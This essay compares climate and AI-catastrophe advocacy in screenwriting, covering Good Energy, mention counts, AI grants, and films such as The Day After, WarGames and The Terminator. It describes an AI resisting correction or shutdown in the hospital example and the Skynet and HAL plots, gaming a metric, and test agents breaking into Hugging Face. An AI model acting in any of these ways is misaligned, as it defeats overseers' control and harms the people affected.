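# Differences between climate change and AI catastrophe as subjects for advocacy in film, television and fiction

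## How climate groups work with screenwriters, and the first attempts to do so for AI

Advocates have tried to bring both climate change and AI catastrophe into film, television and fiction, but climate groups have been doing it for longer. They advise screenwriters on how to include climate change in their stories, publish guides for them, and count how often the subject appears on screen. This work has interested people who worry about AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome in which advanced AI kills a very large number of people or permanently takes control from humanity. A few of them have begun to pay for something similar.

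### The reasoning behind the climate approach

Good Energy, a nonprofit story consultancy in the United States, has gone furthest in working with screenwriters. Its founder, Anna Jane Joyner, had worked for most of her career in communications for environmental organisations. In 2014 a documentary series followed her as she tried and failed to convince her father, an evangelical pastor, that climate change is real. Nugent (2022), in *Imagine if Hollywood Actually Made Realistic Climate Stories*, traces the consultancy to a phone call in late 2018, when Alex Maggio, a writer and producer on the CBS political drama *Madam Secretary*, asked Joyner to help him create a character based on that family quarrel. She wondered why television had so few stories like it, and launched Good Energy the next year with money from donors such as the Sierra Club and Bloomberg Philanthropies.

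Joyner reasons that people get much of their sense of what is normal from stories, so a habit or worry that characters share comes to seem ordinary. She discussed precedents with the screenwriter John August on his podcast, in *Scriptnotes, Episode 547* (2022). Smoking fell after characters stopped smoking on screen, the designated driver became a familiar figure, and jurors who watch forensic dramas are said to expect flawless forensics in court. These examples are only suggestive. Quinn Emmett, a screenwriter who worked with Joyner, pointed out on the episode that warning labels, lawsuits and restaurant bans also helped to reduce smoking, and nobody present tried to estimate film's share.

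Joyner cited survey research from Yale in which about 75% of American adults were at least cautious about climate change, but few of them ever talked about it and most underestimated how much the people around them cared. If that is right, a character's passing mention of climate change is useful even if it persuades nobody, because viewers who already worry in private learn that other people do too.

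According to Nugent, Maggio thinks writers had left climate change out because it became a partisan issue in the late 1990s and network executives grew nervous of alienating viewers, so a generation of writers learned to avoid it. He thinks most executives have since changed their minds, but writers still avoid the subject because it looks enormous, seems to need a great deal of research, and comes with few examples to copy. This diagnosis matters for the method because advisers can supply research and examples, even though they can do little about a hostile network.

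Good Energy suggests ways to include climate change in a script. The smallest are details of the set, such as solar panels on a roof, an electric stove or an electric car. Others are a passing remark, a theme underlying a family story, or a plot driven by climate change. The group released its free online guide for screenwriters in April 2022. Good Energy's *What You’ll Get Out of This Playbook* lists character profiles, case studies of existing scripts, a library of experts willing to talk, and "story seeds" that any writer may legally use. In one of these, somebody's elderly parents refuse to leave their home on a ranch ravaged by wildfires. Staff also run workshops in writers' rooms. Joyner doesn't want the result to feel like "broccoli wrapped in chocolate". Emmett said the team would be content if the guide led a writer to add a single line, but Joyner's goal is for half of all scripts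 to refer to climate change by 2030.

### Counting mentions

Good Energy supported a study that provides a baseline for the 50% goal. It was done by the Norman Lear Center, a research centre on entertainment and society at the University of Southern California (USC). Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal (2022), in *A Glaring Absence*, searched the transcripts of 37,453 films and television episodes from 2016 to 2020, of which 5,760 were films. They looked for 36 keywords, including "climate change", "fracking", "sea level" and "save the planet". At least one keyword appeared in 1,046 transcripts, or 2.8%, and the phrase "climate change" appeared in 0.6%. The word "dog" appeared almost 13 times as often as all the climate keywords combined.

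A mention count of this kind measures how many scripts contain any of a set list of words. Anyone with the same list and a similar database can repeat it a few years later, and 2.8% is low enough that disagreements over the list hardly matter. The count also shows which networks and series the mentions come from. One interested writers' room can shift the figure for a whole network. CBS had 241 mentions, the most of any American broadcast network, and 94 of them came from *Madam Secretary*, the series whose producer had telephoned Joyner.

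Giaccardi and colleagues acknowledge several of the count's limits. They did not check whether each mention had anything to do with climate change, so a superhero who promises to save the planet may count. The count also doesn't measure how deeply a script treats the subject. The most widely seen mention, with 16.4 million viewers, was a joke in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* about a man who sponsors the zoo's penguins because his car burns so much petrol. That episode adds one script to the tally, as does an episode of *Madam Secretary* about climate refugees. Extreme weather came up 4,108 times, and only 10% of those mentions fell in an episode that also contained a climate keyword. Even 10% probably overstates how often characters connect the two, since the researchers looked only for both in the same episode.

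Keyword searches of transcripts also miss anything that is shown but not mentioned, such as a solar panel on a roof, the lightest form of help that Good Energy recommends. They miss allegory too, although the makers of *Game of Thrones* and *Chernobyl* have both described their subjects as metaphors for the failure to act on climate change.

A rise from 2.8% to, say, 10% would show that scripts had changed, but not that advisers had changed them, since writers also read the news and live through heat waves. Nor would it show whether any viewer came away with a different belief. In a survey of 2,003 Americans by Giaccardi and colleagues, 48% wanted more climate stories, but the survey excluded the roughly one quarter of the public least concerned about climate change. Giaccardi and colleagues also note that episodes with climate mentions drew more than 1.2 billion views. That suggests a passing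 mention does not drive viewers away, but it is weak evidence of demand, because people who watched *NCIS* presumably did so for other reasons.

Good Energy has since added a measure that depends on people watching the films. It devised the Climate Reality Check with Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a literature scholar. A film passes if climate change exists in its story and a character knows it. Only feature films set on Earth in roughly the present are eligible, and they need not centre on climate change, according to the test's website. Of the eligible films among 250 popular releases from 2013 to 2022, 9.6% passed, according to Good Good Good's *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year* (2026). Among Oscar nominees, the pass rate was 23% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, according to mxdwn (2026). The 2026 rate is a record, but it is too early to call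 it a trend, because it represents five of sixteen eligible films, and one more or one fewer pass would have changed it by six points.

### What AI advocates would want writers to convey

AI catastrophe could come about in more than one way, and the differences matter to anyone writing a scene about it. People might use AI to kill on purpose. The other main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. Suppose a hospital gives an AI system the job of shortening its waiting list, and judges the system by the length of the list. The system finds that the quickest method is to remove every patient who misses a phone call, and does so. The list gets shorter, but sick people go untreated, which the hospital did not want.

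The catastrophic version has the same structure, but the system is far more capable, controls more of the world and has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching its aim. Unlike the best-known films about AI, this story has no villain, at least not of the usual kind. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other large risks. She told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it", and that real systems "have no malevolence".

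### The nearest AI counterparts

The Future of Life Institute was also the first AI group to put notable money into work with screenwriters. Like the climate campaigners, it went to the Norman Lear Center, whose Hollywood, Health & Society programme gives television writers free briefings from experts on health, safety and security. The Institute's grant notice, *University of Southern California* (2023), records $170,000 for education on the risks of nuclear weapons, on irresponsible uses of AI "such as autonomous weapons", and on positive visions of a future with responsible AI. The money was therefore not all for AI, and the only AI danger named in the notice is a weapon that people build and deploy on purpose.

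A panel that Hollywood, Health & Society describes in *Slaughterbots to Utopias* had the same emphasis, and misalignment was not its main subject. Javorsky and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, appeared with Naren Shankar, an executive producer of the space drama *The Expanse*, and Keith Eisner, who had won an award for a *Madam Secretary* episode called "Killer Robots". Good Energy does something very similar when it introduces writers to climate scientists.

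The larger joint effort was the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Call for Script Entries That Envision a Better Future* (2022) offered five fellowships of $7,500 and a grand prize of $20,000, and promised the finalists mentors and expert consultations while they revised. The organisers wanted pilot scripts set in a peaceful, sustainable and fair future where AI and other technology benefit people. Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) reported nearly 100 entries and named Oriana Schwindt's *Merryville* the winner. It is a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years and where, according to Scientific American's summary, AI serves all the residents equally.

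Blue Sky shares the climate groups' faith in stories and their use of expert advisers, but its approach is different. Good Energy mostly wants a little climate change in shows that are already going to have an audience, whereas Blue Sky is a contest for pilots, and somebody must still decide to make the scripts it produces. The contest also lets a writer win without considering how AI might go wrong. Javorsky defends that choice by arguing that people cannot steer towards good futures they have never imagined. The organisers of a workshop at Stanford made a similar choice. *Stories for the Future 2024* (Levent, 2025) describes how filmmakers and AI researchers paired up there to turn research papers into scenes, under a rule that no scene could present AI as a threat.

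More recent projects address AI risk more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* is a $250,000 grant, announced in May 2026, to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". Its collaborators include PopShift, a series of online meetings between television writers and outside experts. According to the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, PopShift's community has more than 250 writers, who have met over 500 experts, so the project starts with the kind of contacts that Good Energy had to build. Plausible Studios, a collective of writers with backgrounds in machine learning research, forecasting, policy and journalism, writes its own stories about AI futures and offers consulting to film and television. Of these projects, it looks the most like an AI counterpart to Good Energy, though on a small scale.

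Other efforts have different purposes. The Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* assemblies gathered 91 people in early 2025, most of them from the creative industries, to discuss how AI is affecting their work. Google, in *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, has invited filmmakers to pitch shorts about AI. Some safety groups use online video instead of working with screenwriters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. A television series may take years to reach the screen, so it is less attractive to a group that wants viewers soon.

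As of late 2026, no AI organisation appears to do everything that Good Energy does. Consulting and introductions to experts exist, but are at an early stage. There seems to be no open guide for screenwriters on AI catastrophe, and no baseline that advocates could use to judge their own progress. Academics have counted AI in films, but for other purposes.

Both could be built now. Whether they would work is less clear, because Joyner and her colleagues can take a good deal for granted about their subject. They can tell a writer what climate scientists agree on. Floods and heat waves already happen to people much like the characters, who can buy an electric car or complain about a neighbour's truck. Most viewers are already worried but seldom hear anyone say so. When the work began, climate change was so rare in scripts that nearly any mention counted as a gain. The answer depends on which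 of these features the climate approach relies on, and whether AI catastrophe shares them.

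## The case for following the climate approach

People who compare AI with climate change are usually thinking about politics, and see screenwriting as one way to change it. In the 2026 essay *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects that both are mainly policy problems, with existing fixes but too little political will. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He once expected that solving misalignment would take deep new insights, but now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove most of the problem. If he is right, companies and governments need more pressure to act, and stories might help create it. If the technical problem is harder than he thinks, political will is still necessary but will achieve less.

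*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, takes the comparison further. Heat waves, droughts and rising seas all follow from the level of greenhouse gases, much as misinformation, job loss and loss of human control would follow from more capable AI. A story about any one of these harms could therefore, in principle, add to concern about their common cause. The essay recommends patience, citing the Inflation Reduction Act, a US law that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to cutting emissions. Congress passed it after campaigners had spent decades making climate change prominent and building organisations with detailed policies ready. A character's passing worry about AI would contribute to similarly slow change, as Joyner hopes a mention of climate change does.

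Relying on patience is also the weak point of the comparison. The essay put the really serious AI risks in the middle and long run, but conceded that AI would probably move faster than climate change and that a sudden leap in capability was possible. Solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as when the essay appeared, so the climate movement had almost half a century for its solutions to get cheaper. Anybody who expects AI catastrophe within a few years can't wait that long for passing mentions to change what seems normal.

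### One film in place of many articles

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* calls for a faster approach. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The post appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about AI risk. It complains that most writing by AI safety groups is theoretical and reaches people who already agree. Outsiders, it says, associate extinction with the Terminator and dismiss it as silly science fiction, while they worry about deepfakes, privacy and their jobs. It argues that they won't be persuaded by an article on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. As evidence of poor results, the post notes that the six-month pause campaigners had called for never happened, the large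 companies went on spending billions, and the United States came close to a law that would have prevented much regulation of AI for a decade.

People find exponential growth hard to grasp and tend to assume that life will go on roughly as it is, so the post proposes a film with a very slow build-up in which the world ends in the last few minutes. If a danger doubles every ten minutes over a two-hour film, it has reached less than 2% of its final size at the halfway point and only half ten minutes before the end. The story would open in mid-2025 with flawed chatbots and clumsy AI agents, which the characters discuss while everyone else is busy with wars and celebrity news. Companies and executives would be thinly disguised versions of real ones. People would die by means that are easy to imagine, such as small drones that governments had already accepted for mundane jobs.

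A commenter gave another reason to start in the present. If a film moves from things as they are to things that will probably happen soon, viewers will remember it when those things happen. This is clever, but it depends on speed, because films take years to make and an opening set in mid-2025 is already dated. Some of the suggested deaths also involve malicious people with drone swarms, which makes for a story about misuse. The same commenter suggested that a misaligned AI system just trying to follow its instructions might be more frightening than an evil one.

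The post describes ambitious goals for the film. It would teach viewers what alignment means, get AI catastrophe covered on talk shows and in newspapers, and prompt protests that push legislators towards limits on computing power and compulsory testing before AI systems are released. China might also negotiate if it believed that Americans were truly afraid. Most of these results would come years after the film's release and have several other causes, so a funder would struggle to tell whether the film had worked.

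Although the post shares the climate groups' diagnosis, it would spend a great deal of money on a single film. It cites research which found that viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's climate lectures, became more willing to cut their emissions, but it also notes that such effects fade unless something renews them. This fading is a reason to prefer many small mentions to one large film.

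A few years earlier, a writer had doubted that realistic fiction about AI was worth the cost, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money. The story would have to reach a large audience, which few stories do, and insisting on realism might make it less entertaining. Many viewers would then have to take the risk seriously. If each of those steps had a one-in-five chance, the chance of both would be one in twenty-five. The writer was fairly confident of the last step, that wider concern would bring talented people into the field, but still thought the project very unlikely to be worth the time and money, though it had a small chance of great success. One reply suggested that writers who already produce fiction should add some about AI and look for contacts among publishers, which costs far less. The doubts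 about cost therefore apply more strongly to a blockbuster than to advice for existing productions. Even a blockbuster may not need charitable funding, since a commenter on the LessWrong post knew of at least two films about misalignment that the film industry was already making.

### A climate campaigner's advice

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) gives the most detailed advice from the climate side, and is by someone who has spent most of their career getting people and businesses to care about climate change. Of its five lessons for AI safety, the most important for storytelling is that facts and fear did not persuade people. Campaigners improved their graphs, repeated that 97% of scientists agree, and wrote scripts for rebutting denial, hoping that people who understood the facts would put pressure on governments. Little of this related to anyone's daily life. The campaigner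 would rather talk about how summer heat cut days from their daughter's school year in the Netherlands. Constant messages of doom also led many people to denial and helplessness.

Climate campaigners long treated everyday matters as less important, and only later found that these were what got people to care. The campaigner sees AI safety groups doing the same when they lead with bioweapons, coups and cyberattacks. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, the most common worry was job loss, which concerned 64% of respondents, and the least common was rogue AI, at 27%. At a United Nations meeting on AI governance, the loudest applause went to a call for action on AI's effects on children.

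The two arguments for learning from climate contradict each other on fear. The blockbuster post recommends really scaring viewers, whereas the campaigner thinks that fear backfired, and *To Address AI Risks* likewise recommends hopeful messages with something constructive to do. The evidence in *Notes from the other existential risk* is also weaker than its confident tone suggests. A survey shows what an audience already worries about but not what would move it, and applause at one meeting shows even less. Heat in a Dutch classroom and the worst climate outcomes have the same cause, so cutting emissions addresses both. AI's present harms, meaning damage that it already does or is widely said to do, do not always share a cause or a remedy with AI catastrophe. A viewer who becomes angry about job loss, for example, may support retraining or unemployment pay and remain indifferent to catastrophe.

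The other lessons apply less directly to stories. Climate campaigners let the public come to see 1.5°C of warming as a point of no return, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that it was not too late to act. A script that sets a date for the arrival of AGI risks the same embarrassment. The climate movement also treated adapting to a warmer climate as surrender, and the campaigner suspects that AI safety groups similarly neglect ways to help society absorb shocks. The movement portrayed China as a country that would always obstruct climate action, although China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. A screenwriter looking for a villain in a story about an AI race might make the same mistake.

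Finally, they expected too much from crises. The campaigner adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones, all at once. Climate change was causing floods and hurricanes long before the school strikes began. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaigner saw the shock fade as people were reassured that the companies had deliberately switched off safeguards for a test, and thought AI lacked a broad movement to keep up the pressure. By this reasoning, a blockbuster would at best be an artificial crisis, and its effect would depend on who was organised to use it. People disagree about whether AI can have such a movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2026) describes little cohesion between striking Hollywood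 writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who study the singularity, and cites the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks the issue is ill-suited to a broad coalition.

The campaigner concedes three differences that weaken the analogy between climate change and AI. First, climate change has billions of emitters, whereas only a handful of companies and perhaps two dozen states matter for advanced AI. This could make AI the easier problem, but it also means that changing the habits of millions of viewers does less to solve it. Second, AI's developers promise benefits that nobody expected from fossil fuels, such as a cure for cancer, and are working to deliver them, so restraint is harder to defend. Third, climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, while AI safety researchers are still working on one and may not have enough time.

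### What two films did in 1983

Advocates of storytelling often turn from climate to nuclear war, because two 1983 films seem to have changed an American president's mind. The blockbuster post's main example is one of these, *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, sicken and starve. The post also cites *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film that raised viewers' concern about climate change, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones that campaigners showed at the United Nations. It credits *Slaughterbots* with later regulations but doesn't identify any.

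ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people. Ronald Reagan had already watched it at Camp David, and in his diary entry of 10 October he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". David Craig, who has researched the film's history, makes the strongest claim for its influence. Citing historians, he credited it with a complete reversal in Reagan's rhetoric, tone and policy in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). Craig's article *The Day After* (2023) is more cautious and credits the events of that autumn, including the film.

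Reagan did become more conciliatory towards Moscow, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. But in the diary passage about depression that advocates like to quote, he went on to write that his own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. His entry of 18 November 1983, two days before the broadcast, is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the film converted him. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned for his secretary of state, George Shultz, to appear on ABC afterwards and present it as a reason to continue existing policy. Gizmodo concluded from the two entries that Reagan thought the film vindicated him.

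Reagan also seems to have feared nuclear war long before he saw *The Day After*. His November diary entry records a "most sobering" briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he had requested in October 1981. In March 1983 he had called for weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles. Some historians trace his fear to the 1980 campaign or earlier, and Paul Lettow portrays him as a man on a quest to abolish nuclear weapons. On the day he dismissed the film as propaganda, he also wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended it. He was softening, but he didn't connect this with the film. The historian Luc-André Brunet sensibly concludes in Brunet and Fryers's *Can anybody hear us?* (2023) that the film was one factor among many, and that people who credit it with redirecting the Cold War exaggerate. Nicholas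 Meyer, the film's director, says the telegram in which Reagan supposedly thanked him is a myth.

The case that the film affected public debate is stronger. Overpeck (2012) traces how it produced weeks of news coverage and drew more of the public into the argument over nuclear policy. But it had a lot of help from an established anti-nuclear movement. A million people had marched to Central Park against the arms race in June 1982, and activists obtained a copy of the film before the broadcast and organised screenings and discussions. ABC also followed the film with a debate among guests such as Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara. An AI film would have a weaker movement behind it and, as Mark Fryers points out in his conversation with Brunet, television no longer brings half a country together on one evening.

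*WarGames* is less famous as a political film, but its effect is better documented. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a world war. According to Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, Reagan saw it on 4 June 1983 and four days later interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot. He asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether such a thing could happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan issued a directive on computer security.

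Government records support the story but give the film a smaller role. A routing slip with the White House's draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) shows that a working group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question. Its task was to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The draft added computer systems, which an official noted was a significant change in scope. The White House directive of September 1984 continued programmes begun under the 1977 policy. Officials were therefore extending an existing policy, and the film probably helped to get computers included, or at least made the subject urgent.

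Congress also noticed *WarGames*. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* quotes an account of a 1983 hearing that opened with a clip of the hero changing his school grades. Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* reports that legislators screened the film while they worked on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The film drew attention to outside hackers, who made a better story, although dishonest employees were a much larger source of computer crime.

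The most useful part of Kaplan's account for anyone advising screenwriters comes before the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had warned in a 1967 paper that networked computers would be open to intruders. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network found the paper annoying and begged not to have to deal with security yet. In 1980 the screenwriters of *WarGames* telephoned RAND to ask whether someone could reach a military computer through an ordinary phone line. Ware told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. Good Energy offers almost exactly this service, and in Ware's case it got his warning to a president sixteen years after he first published it. But the directive gave the National Security Agency, an organisation built for foreign eavesdropping,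 authority over computers across the country. Civil liberties advocates in Congress objected, and the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, until real intrusions brought it back.

### Nuclear war or climate change as the model

Nuclear war resembles AI catastrophe in ways that climate change does not. It could come suddenly and kill a very large number of people, and a few governments could prevent it by agreement. *To Address AI Risks* draws on climate but suggests that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model in one respect. Clean energy eventually became cheaper than dirty energy, which brought in companies that did not care about the climate. Safe AI is unlikely to be cheaper than unsafe AI, so restraint would have to come from rules.

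Nuclear war had an advantage over AI as a subject for film, though, because everybody in 1983 knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city. People disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was, and about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent it, but *The Day After* could leave open who started the war and spend its time on the consequences. Many viewers doubt that an AI catastrophe can happen at all, so a film about one has to show how misalignment arises and how a misaligned system would gain power. Otherwise the audience will imagine the Terminator. *WarGames* is a closer precedent, because most of its viewers didn't know that a stranger could reach a military computer by telephone, and the plot had to show them how. But that risk was easier to confirm than the risk from AI. When Reagan asked whether such a break-in was possible, Vessey could get an answer within a week from officials who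 already knew.

A shared understanding of the danger of nuclear war did not end the arms race. *How do we govern AI well?* uses the arms race to argue that governments can see a catastrophe coming and still compete their way towards it, and quotes McNamara's judgement that luck prevented nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Reagan's first response to *The Day After* was to want a deterrent. A convincing film about AI catastrophe could similarly make officials more determined that their own country should build the most powerful systems first.

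## Three cases for asking writers for something else

When climate campaigners started, screenwriters hardly touched their subject. Films about murderous AI have been popular for decades, so instead of asking for more, some people who care about how AI appears on screen want writers to show the danger differently, write about harm that AI already does, or imagine a future in which AI turns out well.

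### A danger without hatred

Portrayal correction means changing how films show a subject, whether or not the number of films about it changes. Its supporters complain most about *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends an android back in time to kill the future resistance leader's mother. Javorsky, who found a Terminator in every article about the Future of Life Institute's early work, also told Scientific American that people picture a powerful AI as a machine with a "Machiavellian soul". News editors have encouraged this idea. BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019) describes outlets that used stills from the films to illustrate fairly small technical advances.

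Part of the complaint is that science fiction makes AI risk look silly. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on the subject because people picture robots that loathe humanity and conclude that the whole idea is ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn of AI catastrophe, said in 2018 that people on all sides of the argument were annoyed by the Terminator films. In his view, nobody sensible expects computers to start wanting to be unkind for no reason.

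A better reason to correct the familiar story is that it teaches people to look for the wrong signs. Viewers who have learned that AI turns dangerous when it becomes conscious and hates us can reassure themselves that a chatbot isn't conscious. But the hospital system with the waiting list could harm patients without having any feelings about them. A misaligned system might also be polite and useful until somebody tried to correct it.

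More films about AI would not fix this by themselves. In 2023 the film magazine Empire listed four recent releases with menacing AI, including *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* and *The Creator*. All four would count as progress if progress were measured by mentions of AI. But when Empire asked Stuart Armstrong whether they were a vision of the future, he answered that "all AI movies get it really, really wrong". Armstrong was a researcher at Oxford and a co-founder of Aligned AI, a company that aims to keep AI under human control. His explanation was that humans make these films for humans and generally about humans.

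Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, explains why writers keep returning to machines of this kind. A film needs characters who want things, and usually actors to play them. She quotes the director Willi Kubica, who likes AI as a character because characters should learn something on their journey. In *Ex Machina*, a programmer falls in love with a robot called Ava, and the audience has to understand that she is a robot and then forget it, as he does. Ava's character didn't result from a lack of research, so an expert's facts might not have changed her. Advisers would have to show writers where else the drama could come from. In the hospital story, it would come from the people around the system, such as the manager who is pleased with the shorter list and the nurse who notices who is missing from it.

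Experts also disagree about what the corrected story should be. Some AI researchers disliked *The Terminator* because they thought AI would never escape control. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, told the BBC in 2019 that "that's not going to happen". According to Futurism, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said at the time that superintelligent systems were very far off. He has since become one of the best-known people to warn about them. A screenwriter who consulted experts in 2019 could therefore have ended up writing about a harmless machine. Stuart Russell, another leading computer scientist, worries about autonomous weapons. The technology site Stuff reports that he thinks the main risk is how well such weapons might follow instructions, which suggests a story about people misusing AI.

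### In defence of *The Terminator*

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug quotes Piper and Yudkowsky to disagree with them. Skluug argues that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. These possibilities make rogue AI a plausible film plot and are also why researchers worry about it. Apart from the time travel, then, the answer to someone who asks whether the danger in *The Terminator* is real is yes.

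According to skluug, the critics also misremember the film. Skynet never hates anybody. A resistance fighter explains that it "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the sequel, Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. This is an example of instrumental convergence. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew for a similar reason. They have discussed disconnecting it, which it sees as a threat to the mission.

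Some of the critics' mistakes are significant. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article with the headline claim that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator* but would be "creepier". He wrongly described Skynet as something people had built to slaughter other people. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned about AI systems that seek influence, Matthews took him to mean influence over people's opinions, but Christiano had meant to include control of the military. In a reply under skluug's post, a commenter who appears to be Matthews admits to not having seen the film in a while.

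In the post, skluug concedes that the war between humans and machines in *The Terminator* is far too even, presumably because there would be no film if humans stood no chance. But if that counts against the comparison, skluug argues, people should call the real danger worse than the film rather than different from it. According to skluug, people who deny the resemblance do so because they are afraid of looking silly. Denying it can backfire, because listeners who are told that AI risk is nothing like the film, and then hear about machines that kill everyone, will wonder what they have missed.

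skluug cites asteroids as a precedent, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the time that work on asteroid detection won lasting support from both American parties. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this with other risks. The order of events suggests why, since the films came out after the public had seen news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter.

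In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias recommends the first two Terminator films as a way to start a conversation about misalignment. He thinks the third, in which destroying the laboratory behind Skynet only delays it, shows that armed forces that fear their rivals would build it again. Yglesias also thinks that even a wrong idea can be useful on screen. He would like a film of Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, with its Three Laws of Robotics, because a hit would give journalists an occasion to explain why such laws wouldn't work. This would be easier for writers than perfect accuracy, but somebody has to be ready with the explanation. Yglesias isn't sure that public awareness matters much.

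The defenders are right about the script, but their case for the film as a teaching aid is weaker. Yglesias himself says that the relevant events happen off screen and that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger playing an android who gets into fights, which is roughly what the critics were complaining about. The sequel also has Skynet rebel just after it "becomes self aware", so a viewer could reasonably conclude that consciousness makes AI dangerous. Both sides should be happy with a film that showed Skynet's reasoning on screen and left out its becoming self-aware.

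### Harm that AI already does

Other critics think even a more accurate apocalypse would be a distraction. Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) describes how the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear power companies always played down the risk of catastrophe. In his account, AI executives do the opposite by announcing that their products might one day wipe out civilisation. This makes today's damage look minor and implies that only the makers can control such products.

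His evidence is a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed the call for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused. The politicians then negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, were concerned with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

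This does show that talk of catastrophe is compatible with light regulation and comfortable for companies. It is weaker evidence of why anyone talks that way. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and supposes that executives noticed what worked. But many academics with no AI company to protect signed the same letters, and a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true. His argument also depends on attention being scarce, so that worry about extinction reduces worry about deepfakes, which experiments can test.

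Kayser-Bril suggests that politicians and journalists probably found extinction more relatable than statistical bias. This means the harms he cares about are harder for a screenwriter to put on film than extinction is.

Hermann reaches a similar view of the risks through film criticism. She is concerned about surveillance, discrimination, exploitation, and governments and corporations scoring and nudging people. She argues that viewers who take fictional AI literally will miss these risks, because a machine with a will of its own seems to have no owner. She borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be the way they are without human intervention. When Skynet decides everyone's fate in a microsecond, few viewers will think about the officials who bought it and connected it to the missiles.

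Hermann would read fictional AI as a metaphor instead. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, represents anyone who wants to be accepted as an equal. HAL can represent an organisation that blames human error because it cannot admit its own flaws, and Skynet can represent the helplessness of a person faced with a dictatorship. On this reading, many films about AI are already about the abuse of power, and their robots don't need correcting. A more realistic Skynet might make matters worse by encouraging people to treat a drama as a forecast. Hermann extends the warning to science fiction about climate change, so her argument is also a problem for the climate approach.

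Her contrast between film and reality is now dated, however. In 2021 she could compare HAL with AlphaGo, a program that only played Go, and Data with Sophia, a robot that followed a script. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone scripting it. A viewer who had taken *2001* fairly literally would have been less surprised by the break-in than one who had read HAL purely as a metaphor for bureaucracy. Her point about ownership still holds, because people at OpenAI chose the test and its safeguards.

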